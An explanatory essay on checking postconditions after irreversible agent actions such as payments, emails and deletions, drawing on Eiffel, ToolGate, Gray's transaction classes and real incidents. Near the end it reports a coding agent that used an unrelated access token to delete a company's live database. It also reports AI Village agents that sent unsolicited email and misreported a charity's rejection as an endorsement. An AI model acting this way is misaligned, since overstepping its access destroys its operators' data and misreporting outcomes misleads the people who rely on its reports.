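# Postconditions on irreversible actions: when the check comes after the damage

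## What a postcondition is and when it is checked

A postcondition is a condition that must be true once an action has finished. After a $200 withdrawal from a bank account, for example, the balance must be $200 lower than before. A precondition must be true before the action may start. In this case, the account must hold at least $200. Computer scientists have used such conditions to reason about programs since the late 1960s, and developers of AI agents now attach them to tool calls, including calls that send messages or record invoices.

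A program can test a postcondition only after the action has run. This order does little harm when the action changes a number in the program's own memory. But when the action sends a payment or an email, or cuts a piece of metal, the test comes after the action has affected the world outside the program. Such actions are irreversible, meaning that the system that took them cannot undo their effects by itself. The database researcher Jim Gray called them "real actions".

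### Who owes what to whom

Much of the vocabulary comes from Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel around a method he named design by contract. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) explains the method with the example of a Paris courier service, in which each side's duties benefit the other. The customer must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not deliver parcels that are too heavy or unpaid.

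In software, the customer is the client, the code that makes a call. The courier is the supplier, the routine (a named piece of code that does one job) that carries out the call. The client must satisfy the precondition, and the supplier must satisfy the postcondition. If the client breaks the precondition, the supplier has no obligation. From here on, "contract" means the preconditions and postconditions attached to one operation, tool or plan step.

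The bank account in Eiffel's *I2E*, an introduction to the language, shows what this looks like in code. Slightly simplified, its withdrawal routine is:

```
withdraw (amount)
   require   amount >= 0  and  amount <= balance - minimum_balance
   do        balance := balance - amount
   ensure    balance = old balance - amount
```

The `require` line is the precondition, the `do` line is the body, and the `ensure` line is the postcondition. The word `old` refers to a value as it stood when the routine began. Without it, the postcondition could describe the final balance but could not specify that the balance fell by the right amount. Using `old` requires saving the earlier value before the body runs, because the body overwrites it.

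The account also has an invariant, a condition that every account must satisfy whenever outside code can reach it. Here the invariant is `balance >= minimum_balance`. It may be false while a routine is running, as long as it is true again when the routine returns.

### What Eiffel does when the check fails

Suppose the balance is $1,000, the minimum is $100 and the client asks to withdraw $200. A bug in the body also deducts a $50 fee. With postcondition checking switched on, the call goes as follows.

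1. On entry, Eiffel evaluates the precondition. $200 is within the available $900, so the call proceeds. Had the precondition been false, the body would never have run and the caller would have received the error, as Eiffel's *Design by Contract and Assertions* explains.
2. The value of `old balance` is $1,000.
3. The body runs and sets the balance to $750.
4. On exit, Eiffel evaluates the postcondition. The balance should be $800, so the condition is false, and Eiffel raises an exception, a signal that interrupts normal execution.
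5. Control passes to the routine's `rescue` clause, if the programmer wrote one. This clause should put the account back into a valid state. It can then order a `retry`, which runs the body again, or end without one, in which case the routine fails and its caller receives an exception in turn.

The caller faces the same choice between retrying and failing. If no routine further up the call chain recovers, the program halts and prints the history of what went wrong. Meyer calls the retry "resumption" and the orderly failure "organized panic". The method does not allow a routine to return normally when it has not met its contract.

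For the state to be valid, the rescue clause only has to restore the invariant, and a balance of $750 already satisfies it because it is above the $100 minimum. The mechanism doesn't restore the original $1,000, so a programmer who wants that must save the earlier balance and write it back by hand. Meyer knew of a stricter scheme, Brian Randell's recovery blocks, which restore the initial state before trying an alternative, but he thought this impossible to implement wherever efficiency mattered.

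Retrying has limits too, because the same faulty body would deduct the same fee a second time. Meyer's example of a useful retry is a routine that asks a user for a whole number and allows five attempts. A failure there comes from invalid input, and the user may well type a valid number on the next try.

### Why a late check is good enough inside a program

This works because the wrong balance is still a number in the program's own memory. The routine has not yet returned, so in a program that does one thing at a time, no other code has read the $750 or acted on it, and one assignment can replace it. The commit, when an effect becomes permanent or visible to others, happens when the routine returns, after the check.

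A programmer can also tell from a failed check which code to inspect, since Meyer treats a false precondition as a bug in the client and a false postcondition as a bug in the supplier. He regards debugging as the main use of run-time checking, and Eiffel's default setting reflects this by evaluating only preconditions. The setting does not affect the result of a correct program. Eiffel's *ET*, a longer tutorial, advises developers to check everything during testing and then, on release, usually to switch checking off or check only preconditions.

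The Eiffel tutorial says that an assertion (the general name for these conditions) governs the relationship between two software modules, not between a module and a human or an external device. Using a postcondition as the last check on a bank transfer therefore goes beyond what Eiffel's designers built it for.

### The same check on a bank transfer

If the withdrawal is replaced with an instant transfer, the body sends an order to a bank instead of changing a number in memory. The bank then credits somebody else's account, which adds a moment to the timeline that the withdrawal did not have.

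| Moment | Withdrawal inside a program | Instant bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The program checks that the balance covers the amount | The program checks that the balance covers the amount |
| Action | The program writes a new balance | The program sends a payment order to the bank |
| Effect leaves the system | Does not happen before the check | The bank credits the payee, who can spend the money |
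| Postcondition | The program compares the new balance with the old one | The program asks the bank what the payee received |
| If the postcondition is false | The program can write the balance again | The money is in an account the program cannot write to |

The withdrawal and the transfer check their preconditions and postconditions at the same points, but the withdrawal commits after the postcondition check and the transfer commits before it. The programmer cannot fix this by checking the same postcondition earlier, because it describes a state that does not exist until the transfer has happened.

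The result of the check also becomes harder to interpret. A program gets a definite answer when it compares two numbers in its own memory, but when it queries a bank, the reply may arrive late, describe an out-of-date state or never arrive. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) separates the "effect channel", through which an action changes the world, from the "response channel", through which the agent learns what happened. Its postcondition checks therefore return true, false or unknown. A false or unknown verdict is no longer clear evidence of a bug in the supplier's code, since a slow network can produce an unknown verdict for a payment that went through.

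A postcondition that uses `old` can be false even after a correct transfer. For example, if a customer's payment arrives in the account during the transfer, `balance = old balance - amount` will be false. It is more reliable for the postcondition to identify the particular payment, its payee and its amount than to compare balances that other people can change.

### Contracts on the steps of an agent's plan

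In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a payment interface or a mail server. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, which can be tool calls, delegated sub-tasks or physical actions. Each step resembles a routine call, with the agent as client and the tool as supplier.

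Tools usually come with a schema that describes the inputs they accept and the outputs they return. A payment tool's schema might require an account number and an amount, but a payment to the wrong supplier would still satisfy it. *Contract2Tool* (2026) distinguishes a schema, which describes how to call a tool, from a contract, which describes when the tool is appropriate and what it changes. Its contracts list the facts a tool requires and the facts it produces, with a risk label and an optional estimate of cost or delay.

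Developers attach the conditions in several places, and the place determines how much a late check can still protect. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of programs that hand part of their work to a language model, puts them around the model call. One example postcondition is that the model's reply must name an available tool. The program checks this after the model answers and before anything uses the answer. A bad reply at that point is only text, so the situation is still the same as in the withdrawal example.

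When a tool has a contract, the system checks the postcondition after the tool has run. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition, and keeps a separate record of facts that the agent may trust. If the precondition is false, the tool does not run. If the postcondition is false, the system discards the tool's result and leaves the record unchanged. In the paper's tests on MCP-Universe, a benchmark built on real-world tools, GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% success with both checks, 52.5% without the precondition check and 46.2% without the postcondition check. However, the postcondition check protects only the record. Discarding the result of a faulty lookup leaves no lingering effects, but discarding the result of a faulty payment does not reverse the payment, so the agent's record no longer matches the bank's.

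Postconditions can also be attached to the steps of a plan. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), the model drafts up to five actions at a time and writes a short expectation beside most of them. After each action that has an expectation, the system compares it with what it observes, and if they don't match, it drops the rest of the batch and plans again. This cut weighted token use, a measure of the model's running cost, by 29 to 35% against agents that decide one action at a time, with broadly comparable task performance. *As Expected?* states that the comparison does not prevent irreversible errors. *RunAgent* (2026) also checks each step's output and retries where necessary, but it moves to the next step once the output passes or it reaches a maximum number of trials. Moving on after the last trial fails would let a failed step pass as a finished one, which Eiffel's exception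 rules forbid.

Postconditions for agents need to be looser than those for bank accounts, because a language model can produce different acceptable results from the same request. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, replaces the single correct result with a class of acceptable outcomes, which may include declining to act or passing the decision to a person. Song illustrates this method with constructed examples but no benchmark, so the paper is more useful for learning how to write a contract than for judging how well one works.

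Models that write postconditions can misuse `old`. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) examined 50 faulty sets of postconditions from two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and traced 54% of the failures to misuse of the contract language or its programming interface. In Java, more than half of these mistakes applied `old` to variables that belong to the state after the call. A reviewer should check that every "before" value in a postcondition existed before the action and was recorded.

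### The example plan

The rest of the discussion follows a three-step plan in which an agent at a small manufacturer pays a supplier's invoice, tells customers about a new delivery date and has a machine cut a cable. Each step has one postcondition, which the agent tests after the step finishes.

| Step | When the effect leaves the system | Postcondition | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
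| Pay the supplier's $4,800 invoice by instant transfer | The bank credits the payee | The supplier on the invoice has received exactly $4,800 for it, once | The bank's payment record and the invoice |
| Email 1,200 customers a new delivery date | The mail server sends the messages on | Each of the 1,200 customers has received one message, and it gives the correct date | The delivery log, the customer list and the production schedule |
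| Cut a cable to length | The blade goes through the cable | The piece has the length on the order, within the permitted tolerance | A measurement of the piece |

A postcondition has to cover the whole intended effect. In an invoice task that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues used for their tests, the postcondition requires a row in the accounts with the right invoice number and amount. Checking only that the row exists would pass a half-written entry. Their other task shows how easy it is to leave out a clause. The agent must activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, but their postcondition formula covers only the account's status and activation time. It omits the message, the only part of the task that leaves the system. To avoid such gaps, the postcondition for the payment above includes the word "once", and the one for the email step counts messages per customer.

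The evidence also differs in quality. The agent can measure the cable directly, but it relies on the bank's record for the payment. For the emails, it relies on a delivery log, which may show only that another mail server accepted a message. Some of the 1,200 verdicts may therefore stay unknown for hours after customers have read the emails that did arrive.

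## What a failed check achieves after an email or a payment

Suppose the agent misreads the supplier's $4,800 invoice and pays $48,000. A second later it queries the bank for the amount the supplier received, compares it with the invoice and finds the postcondition false. The check has worked as designed, but it ran too late to prevent the $43,200 overpayment.

A failed check is still useful because the agent can stop the plan before it emails the customers or cuts the cable. This matters if the same misreading also made the delivery date or the cable length wrong. Some agent software, such as Soteria, halts when a postcondition fails. Halting helps only if the later steps wait for the result of the check. If the agent starts sending the emails before the bank replies, it may learn that the check failed after the emails have gone.

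When a check fails, the system can also alert someone and keep evidence. A person who phones the supplier within minutes probably has a better chance of recovering the money than one who finds the discrepancy at the end of the month. The caller will need the expected and actual amounts, the payee, the time and the bank's reference, all of which the check has just gathered.

A failed check may also expose a fault in the contract. Here the precondition tested whether the account held enough money but did not compare the amount with the invoice. Adding that comparison protects the next payment, but only if someone adds it before the action runs again. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that overdosed several patients in the 1980s, was not repaired in time.

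### Why nobody can call an email back

Mail servers send messages to each other using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. The company's server connects to the customer's server, identifies the sender and the recipient, and transmits the text. If the customer's server replies with a code accepting the message, it becomes responsible for delivering the message or reporting that it could not. The message is then on a machine the company does not control, and SMTP has no command for deleting it. The "recall" button in some office mail programs generally works only when sender and recipient share a mail system, which a company and its customers rarely do.

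An email becomes irreversible once the customer's server accepts it, often within seconds. An administrator can still delete messages waiting in the company's own queue, so a quick check may stop part of a batch from going out.

The word "received" in the postcondition for the email step can mean several things, and the evidence for each arrives at a different time.

| Postcondition | Evidence | When the agent can know |
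|---|---|---|
| The customer's server has accepted the message | The server's reply code | Usually within seconds, but after hours or days if the company's server has to keep trying |
| The message is in the customer's inbox | A bounce message can reveal a failure, but a spam folder normally sends no report | Failure perhaps later, success often never |
| The customer has read it | A read receipt, if the customer's software offers one and the customer agrees to send it | When the customer opens it, or never |
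| The customer has understood the new date | A reply, or what the customer does on delivery day | Days later, or never |

A delivery log normally shows only whether the receiving servers accepted each message. It can show 1,200 acceptances for 1,200 messages with the wrong date, because the servers do not compare the text with the production schedule. If the agent makes that comparison after sending, it can only send a correction. The correction has to reach the same people, and they have to read it and trust it more than the first message. Some customers will act on the first message before the correction arrives.

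### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile during what was meant to be a drill. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's official inquiry, reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:06 | An employee chooses the live alert from a menu that also offers a test alert, and clicks "yes" when the computer asks for confirmation |
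| 8:07 | Staff receive the alert on their own phones and tell a colleague who calls that it is false |
| 8:09 | Staff tell the counties over a dedicated warning line that there is no threat |
| 8:13 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:30 | Staff reach the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which agrees that a second alert may carry the correction |
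| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, television and radio |

The agency knew about the mistake within about a minute, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction through the system that had spread the alert. A late check can still keep an error from spreading further. The cancellation at 8:13 stopped more copies from going to phones that had been switched off or out of range, but it sent nothing to the people who already had the warning on their screens.

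Most of the delay occurred because the agency had no correction ready. Staff had successfully practised the missile checklist 26 times, but none of its 20 steps dealt with a false alert. Oliveira found that the agency's planners had already identified the need for an "all clear" message and could have avoided the delay by writing the procedure in the previous two months. Staff also wrongly believed they had to consult FEMA before correcting the alert, and their first call did not get through.

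The other channels were slow or limited in reach. The agency's tweet went only to people who followed its account. Governor David Ige learned of the mistake at 8:09 but did not pass on the correction until 8:24 because, as MPR News (2018) reported, he did not know his Twitter password. The alert also disrupted communication. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* quotes findings by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, that saturated wireless networks kept officials from reaching each other and that calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's staff.

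McGinnis (2018), an FCC official, testified to the US Senate in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that wireless carriers received and transmitted the false alert within seconds, and that the system gives them no discretion to question an alert. The FCC planned to recommend that agencies send corrections over the same systems as the original alert. For the email step, this means having the recipient list and a way to send a correction ready before the first message goes out.

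Even a prompt correction would have left some harm. Fowlkes (2018) told a House subcommittee in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that the false alarm had made alerts less credible, which is dangerous in a real emergency.

In response to the failure, the agency added a faster way to cancel alerts the same day and an "all clear" option by 24 January. Oliveira also recommended that the confirmation box name the action, for example by asking whether the user really wants to send a real-world missile alert. That might not have prevented this alert, because the employee said he had believed the attack was real and would presumably still have clicked "yes". Requiring a second person's approval seems like the better fix. McGinnis argued that it would have prevented the alert, since nobody else on duty believed the attack was real.

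### The AI Village emails

The staff in Hawaii could see at once that something had gone wrong, but an agent may not detect an error if its postcondition checks only that a message was sent.

In the AI Village project, the non-profit Sage gives AI agents computers, internet access and open-ended goals. On 25 December 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, and sent him a long thank-you message. Pike responded furiously in public.

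The programmer Simon Willison retrieved the project's logs and published the sequence of events in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025). The agent had its own postcondition for the email. It had to click "Send", see the mail program's confirmation and find that the number of messages in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. At 18:43 UTC it reported that all three conditions were met, declared the act complete and began looking for its next recipient.

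Every part of that test concerned the agent's own mailbox. The postcondition did not cover whether Pike wanted the message, and no precondition required the recipient's consent. The complaints showed that he did not want it. It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes AI Village's own summary, in which objections from two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, led the agents to start building an opt-in system instead. The operators also changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited email.

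In the autumn, four agents running on Claude models had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks, according to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published by AI Village. Most of the emails contained factual errors. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached a person. In a reply reproduced by Willison, AI Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith conceded that the team should probably have changed the instructions then.

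Heifer International, the only charity that answered, sent two rejections of a benefits-screening tool the agents were promoting. One agent took its rejection as a sign that the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the others that Heifer had "validated" it. The agents then repeated and embellished the claim in dozens of emails to other organisations. A check made after an email is sent can prevent the next one only if whoever judges the reply interprets it correctly, which is a reason not to leave that judgment to the agent that sent the email.

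### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

A payment at least leaves a precise record of how much went to whom. S&P Global reported that Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon in August 2020. Citibank also sent them the entire outstanding principal of the loan, out of its own money.

According to INSOL Europe, an association of insolvency professionals, the easiest and perhaps only way to enter the interest payment was to record it as a full repayment of the loan and direct the principal to an internal "wash" account, so that the principal would stay in the bank. The law firm Cadwalader says the bank's software, Flexcube, released any payment as an external wire unless a user overrode that default. Staff did not set the override correctly.

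The bank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve the transaction. A "maker" entered the details, a "checker" verified them and an "approver" made a final review. None of them noticed the error, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*. If the precondition was that three people had approved the payment, it was met. The wires went out on 11 August, and the bank discovered the error the next day.

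An automatic postcondition might have missed the error too. Each wire matched what Revlon owed that lender to the penny, so a check against the outstanding loans would have passed. Only a check against the intended payment of $7.8 million would have caught the error.

Citibank asked for its money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but others kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Citibank sued them for restitution, and they relied on New York's discharge-for-value rule. The rule lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment that settles a valid debt, as long as the creditor did not induce the payment by misrepresentation and had no notice of the mistake.

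On 16 February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman ruled for the lenders. His judgment, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, held that a lender's knowledge of the mistake is judged at the time it receives the payment. The payments exactly matched the debt, which supported the lenders' claim that they had not known. On this reasoning, Citibank discovered the mistake a day too late, because no later warning could change what the lenders had known on receipt.

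In *Citibank v. Brigade*, decided on 8 September 2022, the appeal court set aside the first ruling. Judge Pierre Leval wrote that the lenders could not invoke the rule because the debt was not due for another three years, Lincoln Daily News reported. By 16 December, the bank had settled with all ten remaining lenders, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

Citibank found the mistake within a day but needed about 25 months to win a ruling that the lenders could not keep the money. If its postcondition check had run a second after the wires instead of the next morning, the dispute would have started sooner, but the bank still would not have controlled the funds. A supplier who receives $48,000 for a $4,800 invoice is owed nothing more that it could set against the excess, so the company's legal claim may be simpler than Citibank's was. But the company would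 still have to ask for the money back, and suing could cost a large part of what it recovered.

### What ToolGate does after a failed postcondition

The people in these cases at least stopped and tried to repair the damage once they understood it. Software that treats every failed check as a bad answer may carry on. ToolGate, the system by Liu and colleagues that keeps a record of trusted facts, works this way. Its main algorithm, condensed here with the original line numbers, runs as follows:

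```
 1   start the record from the user's request; no tool has failed yet
 3   the model reads the request and a summary of the record,
     then either answers or asks for a tool
 8   find candidate tools and rank them
10   for each candidate that has not already failed:
11       if its precondition is false, skip it
14       write the inputs for the call
15       run the tool
16       if its postcondition is true:
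17           add the result to the record
19           leave the inner loop
21       otherwise, add the tool to the list of failed tools
25   if no candidate has passed, return "fail"
```

If a tool passes, the model takes another turn at line 3, and this repeats until it answers or reaches a maximum number of turns. If a tool fails at line 16, the algorithm returns to line 10 and tries the next candidate without letting the model decide whether to continue.

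Discarding a failed result and trying another tool is sensible for a lookup. In one example from the paper, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first weather tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, but its postcondition also requires a humidity reading, so ToolGate discards the result, wasting only one query. The second tool also returns the humidity, and its result goes into the record.

With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 85.5%, 93.0% and 91.8% of the tasks in the three groups of ToolBench, a benchmark built on more than 16,000 programming interfaces. The strongest competing method, ToolChain\*, completed 82.8%, 90.5% and 88.5%. ToolGate's lead was larger on MCP-Universe, at 35.5% against 30.0% in navigation, 45.5% against 39.4% in managing code repositories and 90.0% against 85.0% in financial analysis. It also needed fewer tool calls on ToolBench, cutting the average from 6.78 to 4.21.

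Liu and colleagues overstate ToolGate's lead in "win rate", the share of tasks on which AI judges preferred its solution to a baseline's. They report a lead of about 4 to 6% with GPT-5.2, but the leads in their table are 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. With another model, DeepSeek V3.2, ToolGate's win rate in the third ToolBench group was 7.5 points lower than that of ToolChain\*.

On MCP-Universe, preconditions blocked 17.6% of attempted tool calls before they ran, and postconditions rejected another 11.8% afterwards. So about one in seven of the calls that ran failed a postcondition. The paper measures completed tasks, solution quality and the number of calls, but not what the calls that failed a postcondition had already changed.

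### The same rule with a payment tool

Liu and colleagues do not report a test with payments, but we can work out what would happen from the order of the lines. Suppose the agent has two tools that can pay the supplier's invoice, one from its bank and one from a payment service. Each has the precondition that the record lists the invoice as unpaid, and the postcondition that the reply contains a payment reference. The bank makes the transfer, but its reply is empty.

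| Step | The agent's record | What the supplier has received |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | Invoice unpaid | Nothing |
| The bank's tool runs and its reply is empty | Invoice unpaid | $4,800 |
| The postcondition is false, so ToolGate discards the reply | Invoice unpaid | $4,800 |
| The payment service's precondition is true, so its tool runs | Invoice unpaid | $9,600 |
| The reply contains a reference, so the postcondition is true | Invoice paid, $4,800 | $9,600 |

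The payment in the record did take place, but the record omits the other one, and the company has paid twice.

Empty results were the most common reason for a failed postcondition in the MCP-Universe tests, accounting for 6.3% of all attempted calls. An empty reply to a search gives the agent nothing to use, but after a payment it leaves open whether the money has moved. ToolGate's postconditions return only true or false, so they cannot return the "unknown" verdict that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues allow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their largely static test environment may not capture problems such as network delays.

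A stricter postcondition would lead to more payments. Suppose each tool's postcondition instead requires the supplier's own account to show exactly one payment of $4,800, and the first transfer has not yet appeared there when ToolGate checks. The second tool then pays, and both transfers appear. The condition is false because the supplier has $9,600, so ToolGate lists the second tool as failed and responds to the overpayment by looking for a third. By default it retrieves ten candidates, and it would try each one that can pay the invoice.

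The preconditions offer little protection because they read the same record, which lacks the first payment. In the algorithm as printed, they also cannot catch a wrong amount, because line 11 tests the precondition before line 14 writes the amount. This seems inconsistent with the paper's rejection analysis, according to which preconditions blocked calls containing invented file identifiers.

A small change would stop the second payment. The system could write "payment attempted, outcome unknown" into the record before line 15, since it doesn't need any tool's reply to establish that this is true. Every payment tool's precondition would then require that no such entry exists for the invoice. After the empty reply, ToolGate would skip the payment service, run out of candidates and return "fail", and a person could ask the bank what happened. An idempotency key, which lets a provider recognise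 a repeated request, would not be enough here because the payment service has no record of the keys the bank has already received.

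## Sorting actions by whether a late check can still help

To avoid ToolGate's mistake with payments, a reviewer can determine whether a check that runs after each step of a plan can still change the outcome. Database designers sorted actions in a similar way long before AI agents existed, because they needed to know which ones a system could undo when something failed halfway.

### Gray's three classes

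A database groups actions into transactions. Either the whole group takes effect and the transaction commits, or none of it does and the transaction aborts. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorted actions by what an abort requires.

An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no undoing or redoing. A protected action, such as an ordinary change to a database record, is one the system can and must undo. A real action is one that nobody can undo. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, and the commit itself.

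The system logs the old and new values for each protected action so that it can restore the old ones. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth. Following the string back undid his entry but did not revive the Minotaur, which "was not a protected object".

Real actions have to wait until the transaction commits. Until then, the system only records what it is going to do. After the commit, it performs the recorded actions. Each action has a number so that the system does not pay out the same cash twice if it restarts after a crash.

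The system can test a protected action's postcondition after the action and before the commit, while other transactions cannot yet see the new value. If the test fails, the system aborts the transaction and restores the old value. Delaying a real action lets all the other checks run first, but its own postcondition can be tested only after the action. A cash machine can confirm that it has debited the account before it releases any notes, but it cannot confirm that the customer received the right number until the notes are out.

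Gray also described a case that his three classes did not cover. A travel agent books flights, cars and hotels with different companies, and each booking is a finished transaction for the company that accepted it. The agent cannot by itself undo a booking but can usually cancel it. Gray therefore added nested transactions. Other parties can see these before the whole trip is settled, and the system reverses them by running a compensating transaction.

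### The classes proposed for AI agents

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. It calls an action idempotent if it leaves the world unchanged, as reading a file does. A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, deleting a new file undoes its creation. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as sending a correction after an email or cancelling a ticket for a fee. An irreversible action cannot be compensated for, or only at a prohibitive cost. The paper's examples are settling a payment and deleting unique data that has no backup.

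The word "idempotent" can mislead a reviewer here. Programmers normally use it for an action that has the same effect however often it is repeated. A payment with an idempotency key fits that definition but still moves $4,800. "Read-only" would be a safer label.

Zhai and colleagues argue that only different tools, not a better model or planner, can remove the loss from a mistaken compensable action or put right an irreversible one. They define a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and infer from it how many compensable or irreversible actions to expect in a run. The inference holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with nine lookup tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.9 whether it pays once or fifty times, so a reviewer should look at the steps in the plan instead.

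In their experiment, a user changed the request partway through a task, contradicting a compensable action the agent had already taken. One method went back only as far as the first conflicting action, and another started over. The quality scores were similar, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, but the first method discarded 0.78 actions per run and the second 11.41. Correct labels therefore seem useful, but the tools were simulated and already labeled, so the agents never had to classify actions themselves.

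*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) sorts actions into only two classes. An action is reversible if the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, can by itself restore the earlier state from a recent snapshot. Every other action with an outside effect is irreversible, including sending an email and deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime does not control. The class depends on the route a call takes, so a file write is reversible if it passes through the runtime's own buffer and irreversible if it bypasses the buffer.

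*Atomix* (2026) considers whether a system can delay an effect. It separates running a tool call from settling its external effect, and extends this to emails, physical actions and webhooks (automatic messages from one program to another). An email that is irreversible after delivery can therefore still be easy to hold back beforehand.

Applied to the same four actions, the definitions give different labels:

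| Action | Gray | Zhai and colleagues | Metere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a file through a buffer that allows rollback | Protected | Reversible | Reversible |
| Book a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee | Nested transaction | Compensable | Irreversible |
| Send an email to an outside address | Real | Compensable | Irreversible |
| Settle a payment | Real | Irreversible | Irreversible |

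Metere's split works best for late checks because it depends on whether the system itself can withdraw the effect. The label "compensable" is useful later, when somebody has to choose a repair, but it can make an email look safer than it is. Hawaii's false alert was also compensable, even though the correction was slow.

A two-way split puts a great many calls in the irreversible class. Metere would send each of those to a person for approval unless someone has verified the instructions the agent is following, and he warns that overloaded operators end up approving everything. A reviewer who wants to reserve approval for the steps that need it has to know more than whether a call is labeled irreversible.

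### Five questions for each step

When a step only reads information, the agent can discard the result if the check fails. For any other step, the reviewer should answer five questions about the exact route the agent will use.

1. Who holds the changed state? If the agent's own system holds it and can restore it, a late check works much as it does for the withdrawal inside a program. If a bank or another company's mail server holds it, the agent can only ask.
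2. Who has already seen it? Restoring a value does not reverse what other people or programs did after reading it. Databases hide uncommitted changes for this reason. If a second transaction reads a value and commits, the system can no longer cleanly undo the first.
3. How long is the reversal window? The reviewer needs to know when it starts, what ends it and whether the provider guarantees it.
4. What does reversal cost? The cost may be a cancellation fee, wasted material or several days of staff time. If it is close to the value of the whole action, the reversal exists only on paper.
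5. Whose consent does it need? If the recipient can refuse, as some of Revlon's lenders did, the safe assumption is a window of zero.

### The reversal-window test

The answers feed into a simple test. A late check can help only if

```
detection time + reaction time < reversal window
```

Detection time runs from the action to the moment the check returns false. Reaction time runs from that moment until the withdrawal takes effect, including any wait for a person. Both should be the longest plausible times, because an average hides cases where the check comes too late.

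Gmail's "undo send" setting holds a message back for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, whichever the user chooses, so that the user can still cancel it. The setting is meant for people using Gmail's own pages and apps, so an agent that sends through an API should not count on it.

Card payments can have a much longer window. When a shop authorizes a payment, the customer's bank reserves the money, often for about a week, depending on the card network and the type of purchase. The shop can cancel the authorization until it collects the money by "capturing" the payment. After that, the shop has to make a refund, which is a new payment.

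An instant bank transfer leaves no time for a late check to stop it. On FedNow and RTP, the two main instant payment networks in the United States, a transfer normally completes within seconds and is then final. The sender can request a return, but the recipient can refuse.

The detection and reaction times below are invented to show how the test works.

| Case | Detection | Reaction | Window | Result |
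|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail set to 30 seconds, software cancels | 4 seconds | 1 second | 30 seconds | In time |
| Gmail set to 5 seconds, software cancels | 4 seconds | 1 second | 5 seconds | Too late |
| Gmail set to 30 seconds, a person decides | 4 seconds | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | Too late |
| Card authorized at 10:00, captured three days later | 16 hours | 7 hours | 72 hours | In time |
| Card authorized at 10:00, captured at midnight | 16 hours | 7 hours | 14 hours | Too late |
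| Instant transfer, software reacts | 1 second | 1 second | None | Too late |

In both card cases, a nightly check finds the error at 02:00 and staff cancel the authorization at 09:00. The only difference is when the shop collects the money.

The test also gives a deadline for checks that return "unknown". If the window is 30 seconds and cancelling takes one second, the agent has to decide by second 29. When a wrong message would do more harm than a delayed one, the agent should cancel at that point unless the check has returned true.

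If an action passes the test, someone can withdraw its effect in time, but the action may still cause harm before they do.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies to manage bookings, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. An AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

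The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It encountered a mismatch in login credentials while working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent assumed that deleting the volume would affect only the staging environment, but a single `volumeDelete` call removed the live data in nine seconds.

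Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. He believed the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old. On the Saturday, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

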